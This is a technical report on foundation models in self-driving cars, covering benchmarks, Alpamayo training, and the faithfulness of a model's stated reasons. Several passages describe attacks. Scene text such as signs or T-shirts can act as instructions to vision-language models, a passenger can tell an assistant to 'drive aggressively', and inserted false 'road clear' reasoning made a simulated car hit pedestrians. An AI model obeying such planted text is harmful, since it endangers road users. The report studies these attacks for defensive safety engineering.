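People scored 93.3% on the same kind of question with clear images, and their accuracy fell sharply when the images were degraded. The accuracy of most VLMs hardly changed, partly because they weren't using the image much, so the stable scores don't show that they were robust. The largest Qwen2-VL did rely on the image, since its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it. Several models also gave more cautious answers when the question mentioned the damage to the image, sometimes replying that they could not tell. A car's software can often detect that a camera is blocked or has failed, so engineers could include that fact in the query.

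*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, November 2026) presents a more precise test, DriveAnswer, which has two versions of each of its 20,151 questions. One version includes all the camera views and moments needed for the answer. The other leaves out something essential, so the right response is to decline to answer. Five openly available VLMs without special training answered between 30% and 71% of the questions they should have declined. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 83% of questions about motion when it had the evidence, but it got both versions right in only 1% of the pairs. This matters for interpreting the officer's gesture, because a single frame may not show whether a raised hand is holding traffic back or is halfway through a wave.

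Nguyen and colleagues also found that training can largely remove the problem. After they fine-tuned Gemma-4-12B on pairs of this kind, it answered only 0.4% of the questions it should have declined, down from 30.4%, and the share of pairs it handled correctly rose from 44% to 81%. However, the training and test scenes came from the same driving dataset and had evidence removed in the same way, so the results may not hold for other kinds of missing evidence, such as when a lorry hides half of the officer. Even after the most extensive training, the model did not correctly answer about 17% of the questions that had enough evidence.

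Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The best model was right 78.3% of the time in the bad-weather tests and 80.2% at junctions. On questions about hazards at junctions, scores ranged from 34.0% to 80.9%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. They also added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, and the models changed their answers in only 13% to 39% of cases. That range is hard to interpret because the right answer to some questions doesn't depend on the weather. The results for negation are clearer. On questions containing a "not" in the bad-weather tests, five models scored between 37% and 52%, which is about chance or worse, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%.

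Other new benchmarks help testers find the source of a mistake. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 6,650 questions in steps from objects to the whole scene to a driving decision, so a tester can see where a wrong decision began. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes USB, which adds 20 kinds of disturbance to driving on unstructured roads and scores both the decision and the reasoning.

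#### Reading hand signals

A VLM can recognise a gesture and still choose the wrong response to it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested five VLMs on 600 photographs of six hand gestures, combined with eight written situations, such as a person standing in a lane with moving traffic. The models had to choose one of five responses. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the expected response only 53.3% of the time. A rule that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common response for the situation would have scored 58.3%. In a separate text-only test, the models did hardly any better when told the gesture, so recognition was not the main problem.

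GPT-4o's mistakes were also more often the dangerous kind. After recognising the gesture, it failed to call for action in 20.4% of all cases when action was needed, and called for it unnecessarily in 2.9%. But the photographs show ordinary people, not police officers, and a small group of researchers decided what the expected responses were. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and a newer model, or one trained for driving, may do much better.

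There is less evidence on moving gestures. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested VLMs on acted and real traffic gestures, including "stop" and "reverse", and found none accurate enough to trust. Kim and colleagues report that the models in that study scored 0.14 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect and an expert scored 0.70. Public training data is also scarce. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports only one known public dataset of traffic police gestures. It consists of 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese police signals. Companies with large fleets may have far better recordings.

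All of these tests score answers. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that such driving benchmarks usually don't measure whether the vehicle then brakes or gives way more safely.

### Talking to passengers

Waymo has put Google's Gemini into its Ojai robotaxis as a voice assistant. *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Gemini can adjust the music and temperature, answer questions about the neighbourhood, and pass on a request to pull over. Gemini can't control the car's movement or route, and it has no access to real-time driving data. *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验* (钟, 2026) reports that the automated driving system decides when and where to stop, and that Waymo has not published the model version, the response time or how much of the processing happens outside the car.

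Other companies connect their assistants to more of the vehicle. Tesla's December 2025 holiday software update let drivers ask its assistant, Grok, to add or change navigation destinations. Wu and colleagues also list work by TIER IV, a Japanese developer of driving software, on cars that can "think and talk".

A speech function becomes relevant to safety when its mistakes can change what the car or a person does. Mishearing a song title is harmless, but picking the wrong one of two hospitals with similar names makes an ill passenger arrive late. The car may also stop for a remark that was not a request to pull over, or keep going when a passenger says "I can't breathe" instead of "stop the car". Wu and colleagues add that a poorly protected model may accept an instruction such as "Drive aggressively". The usual protection is to let the assistant send only a few fixed requests, each of which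 the driving system can refuse. Waymo's pull-over request seems to work this way.

Even with limited access to the controls, an assistant can cause harm through what it says. A passenger about to open a door might ask whether a cyclist is coming. An assistant without driving data can't answer reliably, and if it says "No" anyway, someone could be hurt. In a driver assistance system, telling the driver that the car "has everything under control" could lead them to stop watching the road. Gangisetty and colleagues found that when VLMs explained wrong answers, they mostly used general safety advice and details that were not in the picture. Such explanations can sound reasonable to a passenger. The assistant therefore needs either reliable data from the driving system or a firm rule to decline questions about the traffic.

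### Instructions from police and road workers

Several incidents show why driverless cars need to understand people in authority. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that got in the way of emergency crews or did not follow police instructions. In San Francisco in 2022, a car that police had pulled over moved forward after the officer walked away. In Austin in 2026, a car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved the car. It is unclear from the reports whether a foundation model was involved, so they are weak evidence of how well VLMs work.

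Stopping is not always a safe response to uncertainty. A planner that stops whenever the VLM's confidence is low may avoid a collision but delay an ambulance. Tandon and colleagues point out that emergency workers often have to go through remote staff or move the car themselves, which delays the response at scenes where seconds matter.

Guidance for the draft UN regulation on automated driving addresses these encounters. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British proposal from April 2026 under which an ADS must have ways to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", including orders to pull over, give way, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff, let the agent drive the car or, in some systems, hand control to a person on board, so the system does not have to understand every instruction by itself. The summary lists lights, sirens,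 audio messages, written signs and light-bar messages as ways to give instructions, but not hand signals. The guidance explains the regulation's requirements without adding new ones.

#### Messages to remote staff

A VLM could also describe the scene to a remote worker when the car needs help. This would save time, but the description affects what the worker looks for. In the Austin school bus case, a description such as "bus stopped, no active signals" would have given the worker even less reason to check the stop arms. This error is realistic, given the poor results on negated questions. Remote workers should therefore see the live images next to any description, and the company should test how often they notice deliberately wrong descriptions.

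#### Written signs that mislead

VLMs can read, which gives them a weakness that older object detectors don't have in the same form. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP, an early vision-language model, identify the object as whatever the label said. Later research showed that words in a scene can also act as instructions to models for robots and driving. An attacker doesn't have to tamper with the car's software, and the words could also be there by accident, on an advertisement or a T-shirt.

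A car can't ignore all text, because some written instructions are genuine, as the British proposal recognises. Engineers can limit what text can change. Hints that permit something risky need stronger evidence, so the car should ignore text that appears to let it pass a red light unless it has other support, such as a recognised officer or a known road closure. The tests should include misleading text along with fog and darkness.

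### Assessing a component

The assessment starts with a requirement specific enough to test, such as "Within 50 m of a police officer, by day and at night, the VLM reports 'stop', 'proceed' or 'unclear' for the car's own lane." "Understands police officers" is too vague to test. The stopping-distance formula then gives a time limit. A car at 25 mph that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 21 m to stop. If the officer first comes into view at 50 m and the rest of the system takes half a second to respond, the VLM has about two seconds. The 410 ms in *DriveVLM* would be fast enough, but the 6 to 12 s estimate in *ParkSense* would not.

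The consequences of a wrong answer depend on the light and the officer's signal, and so do those of silence:

| Traffic light and officer's signal | If the VLM gives the wrong answer | If the VLM gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Green, officer holds traffic back | "Proceed": the car may drive into the ambulance's path | The planner follows the green light, with the same danger |
| Red, officer waves the car through | "Stop": the car holds up traffic | The car waits at the red light and holds up traffic |
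| Red, officer waves to somebody else | "Proceed": the car may enter crossing traffic | The car waits, which is correct |

Engineers then have to trace how each type of mistake affects the trajectory. A useful measure from Ang and colleagues compares safety and progress in the same scene with and without the model's advice. A wrong answer that leaves the trajectory unchanged matters much less than one that moves the car two metres further into the junction.

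Engineers also need to test the whole vehicle when the component gives no answer, a late answer or a wrong answer. In Peng and colleagues' system, the robot uses the planner's own first choice when the VLM fails to respond. At the green light, a car doing the same would drive on, so something else must make it slow down, such as a rule about people standing in a junction. To test late answers, Peng and colleagues simulated delays with a planner that they had deliberately made worse. With the fading bonus, the robot still succeeded in more than 80% of runs at a delay of 5 s. When it followed the VLM's last choice instead, its success rate collapsed at delays beyond 2 s. A test for cars should also have the officer change the signal during the delay. To test wrong answers, engineers can give the planner deliberately wrong hints.

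#### From wrong answers to hazards

These tests supply the numbers for an estimate of risk. As an illustration, suppose a car queries the VLM once every 1,000 miles, 5% of the answers are wrong, the planner acts on 20% of the wrong answers, and 10% of those actions create a hazard. The number of hazards per query is

*0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001*

or one hazard per 1,000 queries, which is one per million miles. The estimate also shows where improvement would help. Halving the share of wrong answers that the planner acts on reduces the risk as much as halving the VLM's error rate, and may be easier.

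Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one applies to the cases that remain after the previous step. In practice, one team may measure the VLM's error rate, another may feed wrong answers to the planner in a sample of ordinary scenes, and a third may judge how dangerous the resulting movements are. Their averages can all be right and the product still far too low, because low sun or flashing lights at night can confuse the VLM, weaken the perception that the planner would use to reject a wrong answer, and make it harder for other drivers to react.

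Suppose 10% of queries come in such difficult conditions:

| | Difficult conditions (10% of queries) | Ordinary conditions (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's answer is wrong | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Planner acts on a wrong answer | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| The action creates a hazard | 55% | 5% | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, but the difficult conditions alone now produce 0.10 × 0.32 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 0.0114 hazards per query. Ordinary conditions add very little. The total is close to 12 hazards per million miles, twelve times the first estimate. Engineers can avoid this mistake by calculating the risk separately for each condition, or by testing the whole chain in the conditions where the VLM is most often wrong.

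Repeated queries cause a similar problem. If the VLM misreads the officer's gesture because of an unusual uniform, it will probably misread it each time, so the chance that three answers are all wrong stays close to 5%. If the answers were independent, that chance would be 1 in 8,000. The next car in the fleet runs the same model, so it may make the same mistake at the same junction a minute later.

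## Foundation models as the core controller

A core controller has no planner to filter its mistakes, so a misread police gesture can directly change where the car goes. Developers accept this risk because they expect a model that learns the whole task to drive better than a chain of separate programs.

### How a model learns to drive

NVIDIA's Alpamayo series is a good example because the company has released the models and described much of the method. The largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to NVIDIA (2026), all three generations share the same basic design, but only the first, now called Alpamayo 1, has a full research paper. Many of the details below therefore come from that paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

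#### Pretraining

The model acquires general knowledge before it learns to drive. Alpamayo 2 Super starts from Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, a 32-billion-parameter VLM. For the first Alpamayo, NVIDIA trained the starting VLM on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to teach it how physical objects behave. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving examples, labeled with the objects that mattered and the reasons for the car's next action. At this stage the model can describe a street but can't yet produce a path through it.

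#### Imitating recorded driving

Each training example contains camera images, the car's recent motion and the path the car then took. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its path is close to the recorded one. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists about 115,000 hours of video.

Alpamayo doesn't predict positions directly, because *Alpamayo-R1* found that noise in the recorded positions made training harder. For each tenth of a second, the model predicts an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which is how sharply the path bends. The car's next speed *v* and heading *θ* follow from

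*v(next) = v + a·Δt*

*θ(next) = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²*

where *Δt* is 0.1 s. The positions follow from the speeds and headings. A car at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) with a steady acceleration of −3 m/s² loses 0.3 m/s at each step and stops after about 25 steps. This method rules out impossible movements, such as a sudden jump sideways, but the model can still choose a feasible path that hits someone.

The model also learns to precede each trajectory with a reason, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." To write these reasons, human labellers first watch the two seconds before a decision and list what might have caused it. They then watch the next six seconds to see what the car did. This order prevents them from citing a cause that had not yet appeared. Large general models such as GPT-5 write most of the reasons, and people check about a tenth. Alpamayo 2 Super learned from about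 3.7 million of them.

#### Reinforcement learning

Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so a model trained to imitate recordings of them has few examples of how to recover. If the model drifts slightly, it enters a situation that was rare in its training data, and its next error may be larger.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. NVIDIA's method compares several attempts at the same scene. If attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

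*Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄*

where *r̄* is the average reward for the group. Suppose four paths past a parked van score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so training favours the first two. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the reward depended on the quality of the written reason, whether the trajectory matched it, and the trajectory itself, with penalties for collisions and jerky movement.

Scoring attempts on recorded scenes doesn't fully solve the drifting problem, because a recording can't show what would have happened after each attempt. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, which trains the model in closed-loop simulation so that it learns from the consequences of its own braking and steering. In August 2026, AlpaGym supported only Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on Alpamayo 2 Super, but its model card and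 announcements don't specify whether that training was closed-loop.

#### Fitting the model into a car

Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 76 GB of memory in NVIDIA's test on a data-centre processor. DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars, has 64 GB, so the model as tested would not fit. NVIDIA therefore treats it as a teacher for smaller models, which can learn to copy either its outputs, including trajectories, or its internal features.

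日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry event in Japan, puts the in-car model at roughly 2 billion parameters. NVIDIA distills it from a larger model and stores its weights at lower precision. The larger model combines a 32-billion-parameter VLM with a 2.3-billion-parameter trajectory generator, which can't drive without the VLM. In the planned vehicle, a conventional driving stack also proposes a trajectory, and another layer of software chooses between the two trajectories.

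NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. Its published scores for Alpamayo 2 Super are for the teacher model, not the distilled ones.

#### Producing a trajectory

At each decision, the model processes the images, writes its reason and generates a trajectory. The trajectory generator, which NVIDIA calls the action expert, starts from random numbers and turns them into accelerations and curvatures in a few steps. *Alpamayo-R1* reports these times:

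| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encode the camera images | 3.4 ms |
| Process the images and other inputs in the VLM | 16.5 ms |
| Write the reason, about 40 word pieces | 70 ms |
| Generate the trajectory in five steps | 8.8 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

At that rate the car gets about ten trajectories a second. Each has 64 points and covers 6.4 seconds, but the car follows only the beginning of each one before the next replaces it. The times come from a powerful workstation graphics card, so they don't show how fast the distilled model runs in a car.

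The model spends about 70% of its time writing out its reasoning and would need only 29 ms without that step. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck, followed by trajectory generation. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to shorten the reasoning or leave it out when the model runs in the car.

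### What Tesla, Wayve and Chinese companies have disclosed

Tesla has described its system mainly in release notes and talks. The 2024 release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software describe a single end-to-end network for city streets. According to Tesla, the network learned from millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. No research paper supports these claims, and the notes don't give the network's size or describe any pretraining. Tesla sells the software to car owners as driver assistance, and only its small Texas service runs without safety monitors.

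Wayve, a British company, licenses driving software to carmakers. Nissan announced in April 2025 that the next version of its ProPILOT driver assistance would use Wayve's software from the 2027 financial year. Wayve's published research includes LingoQA, a benchmark that scores a model's answers to questions about driving scenes. It measures how well a model describes a street and explains driving decisions, but it doesn't measure how well Wayve's commercial model drives.

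*DriveVLM*, by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Tsinghua University, reports a test on a production car of a version that paired a VLM with a conventional driving system. In March 2025 Li Auto announced MindVLA, which combines vision, language and action in one model, and later that year it began putting a VLA in customers' cars as driver assistance. The results in *DriveVLM* are for the older design, so they are weak evidence about the VLA.

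Momenta, a Chinese supplier, is developing a model called R7, which it pretrains on large amounts of real driving data. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special reports that Momenta says it works with 26 carmakers and intends to use one line of technology for both mass-market cars and driverless vehicles. This describes the company's strategy and doesn't show how safely R7 drives.

#### EMMA's limits, two years later

Waymo researchers built EMMA, a prototype based on Gemini, in 2024. It wrote a four-part rationale before producing a path. The researchers reported three limits: EMMA could process only a few image frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

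Alpamayo 2 Super eases the limit on images by accepting four frames from each of seven cameras. It still has no lidar or radar input and is still too large to run in the car. NVIDIA addresses the size by distilling it into a smaller model, so the quality of that smaller model is a central safety question.

### The argument for a core model

Supporters of using a foundation model as the core controller make four claims. Each has some evidence, but several also support designs in which the model is only a component.

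#### Hand-built interfaces discard information

A perception program may represent a person beside a parked van as a box with a speed and a direction. If its output has no field for the fact that the person is a child chasing a ball, the planner can't use that fact. A system trained as a whole can learn to pass on whatever information helps it choose a path.

Waymo's and GM's designs support this claim. Both companies value readable outputs, yet both also pass embeddings to the part that generates the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* compared three small models on difficult scenes by having each produce six trajectories and measuring how far the best one was from the recorded path. The average distance was 0.994 m for a model that output only trajectories, 0.928 m for one that first chose from a fixed list of actions, and 0.868 m for one that first wrote a reason. The richer intermediate step helped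 more than the narrow one. But all three models also had the images, so the experiment doesn't show how much a planner loses when it receives only a list of objects.

The claim's main weakness is that a company can keep the list and add the embeddings, as Waymo and GM do. Lost information is a reason to train the parts together, but it doesn't show that a foundation model has to choose the path.

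#### Rare situations need general knowledge

No company can record every unusual event. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. A model with broad knowledge could recognise that the next lane is clear and that the car may cross the dashed line, even if its driving data contains no fallen trees.

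*Alpamayo-R1* reports that training a model to write out its reasons improved its trajectories by about 12% in difficult scenes and 5% in ordinary ones. In closed-loop simulation of 75 difficult scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, which suggests that broad knowledge matters. But the benchmark scores reasoning, and a model that reasons well about a scene may still choose a poor path.

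A foundation model can also supply general knowledge without being the core controller. Waymo's driving VLM recognises a burning vehicle, and another part of the system decides where to go. KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter model finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in simulation, which suggests that much of driving doesn't need a large model. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters still produce made-up answers, and that a car can't simply refresh the answer.

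#### Performance grows with data

*Alpamayo-R1* trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on different numbers of video segments. Its average error was 1.016 m with 100,000 segments, 0.880 m with 500,000 and 0.874 m with 2 million. Increasing the data fivefold cut the error by 13%, and a further fourfold increase cut it by less than 1%. But every run had the same limit on training steps, and a bigger model trained for longer might have gained more from the extra data. In a separate comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters had an error 11% lower than the smallest model's.

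The case for scale looks weaker in the later models. Alpamayo 2 Super has over three times as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5 and was trained on 44% more hours of video, but its error on difficult recorded scenes was 0.911 m, compared with 0.916 m for the smaller model. In closed-loop simulation, it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap.

The step from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5 was much larger, from 0.73 to 1.37. Both models have 10 billion parameters, and NVIDIA lists 80,000 hours of video for each. Alpamayo 1.5 used a newer VLM and reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training method can matter more than the amount of data.

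These simulation scores also show that a large model on its own is far from good enough for driverless use. *Alpamayo-R1* defines the score as the average number of kilometres between events such as leaving the road or coming too close to another road user. A score of 1.50 would be far too low for a robotaxi. But the scenes are difficult, the simulated images are imperfect, and the teacher was tested without the second driving stack planned for the car.

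#### One model transfers to new cities and cars

Laura Major, the chief executive of the robotaxi developer Motional, says transfer matters commercially because a company with many specialised models has to collect data, retrain, test and fix unusual cases for each one when it enters a new city. She argues in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* (Major, 2025) that adaptable foundation models reduce this work.

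Some evidence suggests that models can transfer to new places and different cars. *Alpamayo-R1* tested its models in areas excluded from the training data. Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super can work with different numbers of cameras, which makes them easier to use in different cars. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, the Japanese developer Turing demonstrated its car driving without extra training for the location. Such a demonstration shows that a car can complete a drive, but not how often it would fail.

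Transfer can also fail badly. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, tested Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, whose images look different from the real video in the model's training data. On an empty suburban road, the car got stuck in all four trials, and the model generated explanations that included speed bumps and animals that weren't there. A new city would differ less from the training data than computer graphics do, but each new ODD still needs its own evidence, because good results in Las Vegas don't show how the model handles snow in Pittsburgh.

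#### The claim that end-to-end systems stall

Waymo and Motional both argue that training a single network end to end is not enough for driverless service. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard for a service as large as its own. Motional's Major writes that such a system can get to 80–90%, perhaps 95%, of a solution, but that this is not good enough to remove the driver. She doesn't say what the percentages measure, so nobody can check them against test results.

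Waymo and Motional both benefit if customers and regulators agree with them. Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes favour its long head start in testing and data. Motional is selling a compromise that combines foundation models with separate safety backstops. The supporters also have commercial interests. NVIDIA gives its models away but sells the processors that train and run them, while Tesla and Wayve have built their products on the assumption that end-to-end driving will work.

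Tesla's service without safety monitors is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that such a system always needs a supervisor. It doesn't show that the system meets Waymo's safety bar, because that depends on how often the cars crash. The claim also covers only "pure" systems, so we can infer little from it about a core controller with an independent checker or a second driving stack.

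### What engineers can no longer check

When a single network turns images into a trajectory, engineers have no separate pedestrian detector to set requirements for, so they can only set requirements for the whole car's behaviour, such as stopping before it reaches a pedestrian.

Testing perception and planning as a single network takes many more tests than testing them separately. Suppose perception has to work in 20 combinations of light and weather, and the planner has to handle 30 traffic situations. If the two stages were independent, 50 sets of tests would cover them. A single network needs tests in all 600 combinations, because a planning error may appear only when a certain situation occurs in low sun. The difference is smaller in practice, since modular systems also need tests of how their stages work together.

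Engineers also can no longer trace a failure to one component. If a modular car hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van, its records can show whether the perception module missed the person, the prediction module wrongly predicted that they would wait, or the planner left too little room. When a foundation model is the core controller, the error may be spread across billions of parameters. Retraining on similar scenes may fix it, but engineers can't tell from the parameters whether the model has learned to respond to people behind vans in general or only behind that kind of van.

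Small changes to the input can also have wide effects. The Uber team found an extreme case in ORION, a research VLA with code from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars. ORION writes text about the scene before it produces a trajectory. One text made the car plan to travel an average of 0.44 m less over three seconds, and shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect. When the team replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, an input engineers would be unlikely to test, the reduction nearly doubled to 0.85 m.

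A core model can still produce readable outputs. Alpamayo 2 Super can answer questions about a scene and draw boxes around the objects it mentions, so engineers can ask whether it has detected a pedestrian. If it answers no, they have probably found a problem, but a yes doesn't show that the model's trajectory takes the pedestrian into account.

### Do the model's reasons explain its driving?

Supporters of VLAs reply to these concerns that the model can give written reasons for its actions. NVIDIA argues that developers can use these reasons to connect what the model observed with the action it chose, and that the reasons support safety work under ISO/PAS 8800. If so, they would restore some of the evidence that engineers lose when they remove the separate stages.

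Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the reasoning and checking whether the trajectory changes to match. For example, if they replace "keep lane" with "turn right", a model with fully faithful reasoning turns right.

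Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee this. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the action expert draws on the VLM's stored internal state for the whole input, including the images, the car's motion and the written reason. Information about the pedestrian can therefore reach the trajectory without passing through the written reason.

#### Agreement between words and path

NVIDIA used rules to measure how often a small Alpamayo model's written reasons agreed with its trajectories. After imitation training, agreement scored 0.62 out of 1. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the quality of the reasons, their grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 0.53 and the trajectories got slightly worse. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85 and the trajectories improved.

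A model's stated reason can match its action without having caused it. For example, a red light might separately cause the model to write "slow down" and to brake. The Uber team found this pattern in ORION. Its words matched its actions more often overall than Alpamayo 1.5's did, but shuffling the words barely changed its path. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches were due to timing, because the car had often already slowed to a crawl while the model was still generating instructions to slow down.

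#### Changing the words

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four VLAs gave on recorded driving scenes. Any rewording can shift a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The table shows the average shift in the trajectory and how often the trajectory ended on the side stated in the original reason.

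| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

ORION and AutoVLA, another research model, reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning, but a wrong decision in the text moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reason from the text moved the path hardly more than a paraphrase did. So on average, Alpamayo 1.5 didn't need the text to find its path, though false text could still push it off course.

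The left and right results may understate how well Alpamayo's paths match its statements. Manalu and colleagues compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended, but some of Alpamayo's statements describe small movements within a lane, such as a nudge to the right around a parked lorry. If the road bends left, a car can nudge right and still finish on the left. In the other dataset, AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many were full turns, which are easier to match. The edits to the text don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

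The team also edited the images to remove the object that the model had identified as important. The object no longer appeared in the new reasons, which suggests that the models do base their reasons on the images. But the new path did not always follow the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

#### When the words do steer the car

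The Uber team found a stronger link between text and driving in Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated road, false text about a car ahead made the vehicle travel 20 m less over about six seconds. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened the planned path slightly. The effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because the unfamiliar simulated images may have made the model rely more on text.

A stronger link between reasons and actions makes the reasons more informative, but it also lets false reasons cause crashes. The team placed obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Without the false statement, it stopped every time. The statement therefore had the most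 influence where the visual evidence was weakest, as it would be for a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

#### Training for faithful reasons

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without improving its explanations. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare the reasons generated by two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The later version often produced better trajectories even when its reasons were no better or worse.

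The same team trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to score whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene and the step before it. When they used those scores as a reward, their measure of faithfulness was 4% higher than when they trained for agreement between reasoning and action, and 18% higher than when they trained only for accurate trajectories. The resulting model also responded 1.6 times as well as an existing leading model to rare, artificially edited scenes. But the team shows mathematically that even perfect consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model can write a consistent account while choosing its action in some other way.

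Distillation may again weaken the link between a model's reasons and its trajectories. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that a faster model may keep the performance gains from training on reasons but lose their faithfulness. A student could learn to copy both the teacher's trajectories and its reasons well, with little connection between them. Engineers who want to use the reasons as safety evidence would therefore have to repeat the text edits on the 2-billion-parameter model in the car.

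## Checks that run alongside the model

Nobody can verify a core controller by reading its billions of parameters. Some developers argue that they don't need to, as long as a simpler system checks each trajectory before the car follows it. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument during a test drive described in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026). He said of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do", and gave this as the reason for keeping a conventional driving system in the car. If the argument holds, engineers can focus on verifying the run-time checker.

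### An older idea from control engineering

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes Simplex, a design that pairs a high-performing controller too complex to verify with a simpler one that performs less well but can be verified. The complex controller stays in charge only while the simple one could still recover from whatever happens next. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has new flight control software and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

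The switch only has to check whether the verified controller can still avoid a collision, so it doesn't need to evaluate the complex controller's decisions. Suppose a car at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) approaches a stationary lorry, and the verified controller can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 32 m to stop, and the car covers another 5 m if checking and switching take up to 0.3 s. The complex controller can therefore stay in control until the gap shrinks to about 37 m.

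A check that runs alongside the model works well when instruments can measure everything that matters, such as an aircraft's speed and height. A car's safety also depends on detecting people, and a child may step out when the car is already too close to stop. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *ARGUS* that Simplex-Drive, a version of this approach for cars, avoids collisions in a highway simulator but does not deal with real sensor perception. Guan and colleagues still list run-time safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

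### What has to be true

For a checker to make an untrusted model safe, five things have to be true:

- The checker can recognise an unsafe trajectory.
- It detects hazards that the model missed.
- It acts in time.
- A safe alternative exists.
- Its interventions don't create new hazards.

A checker can recognise a collision with a detected object fairly easily, because it only has to compare predicted positions. Other dangers are harder to express as rules. A path through flood water, like the one the Waymo car took in April 2026, may break no traffic law and hit no object, so a checker that tests only for those two things would approve it.

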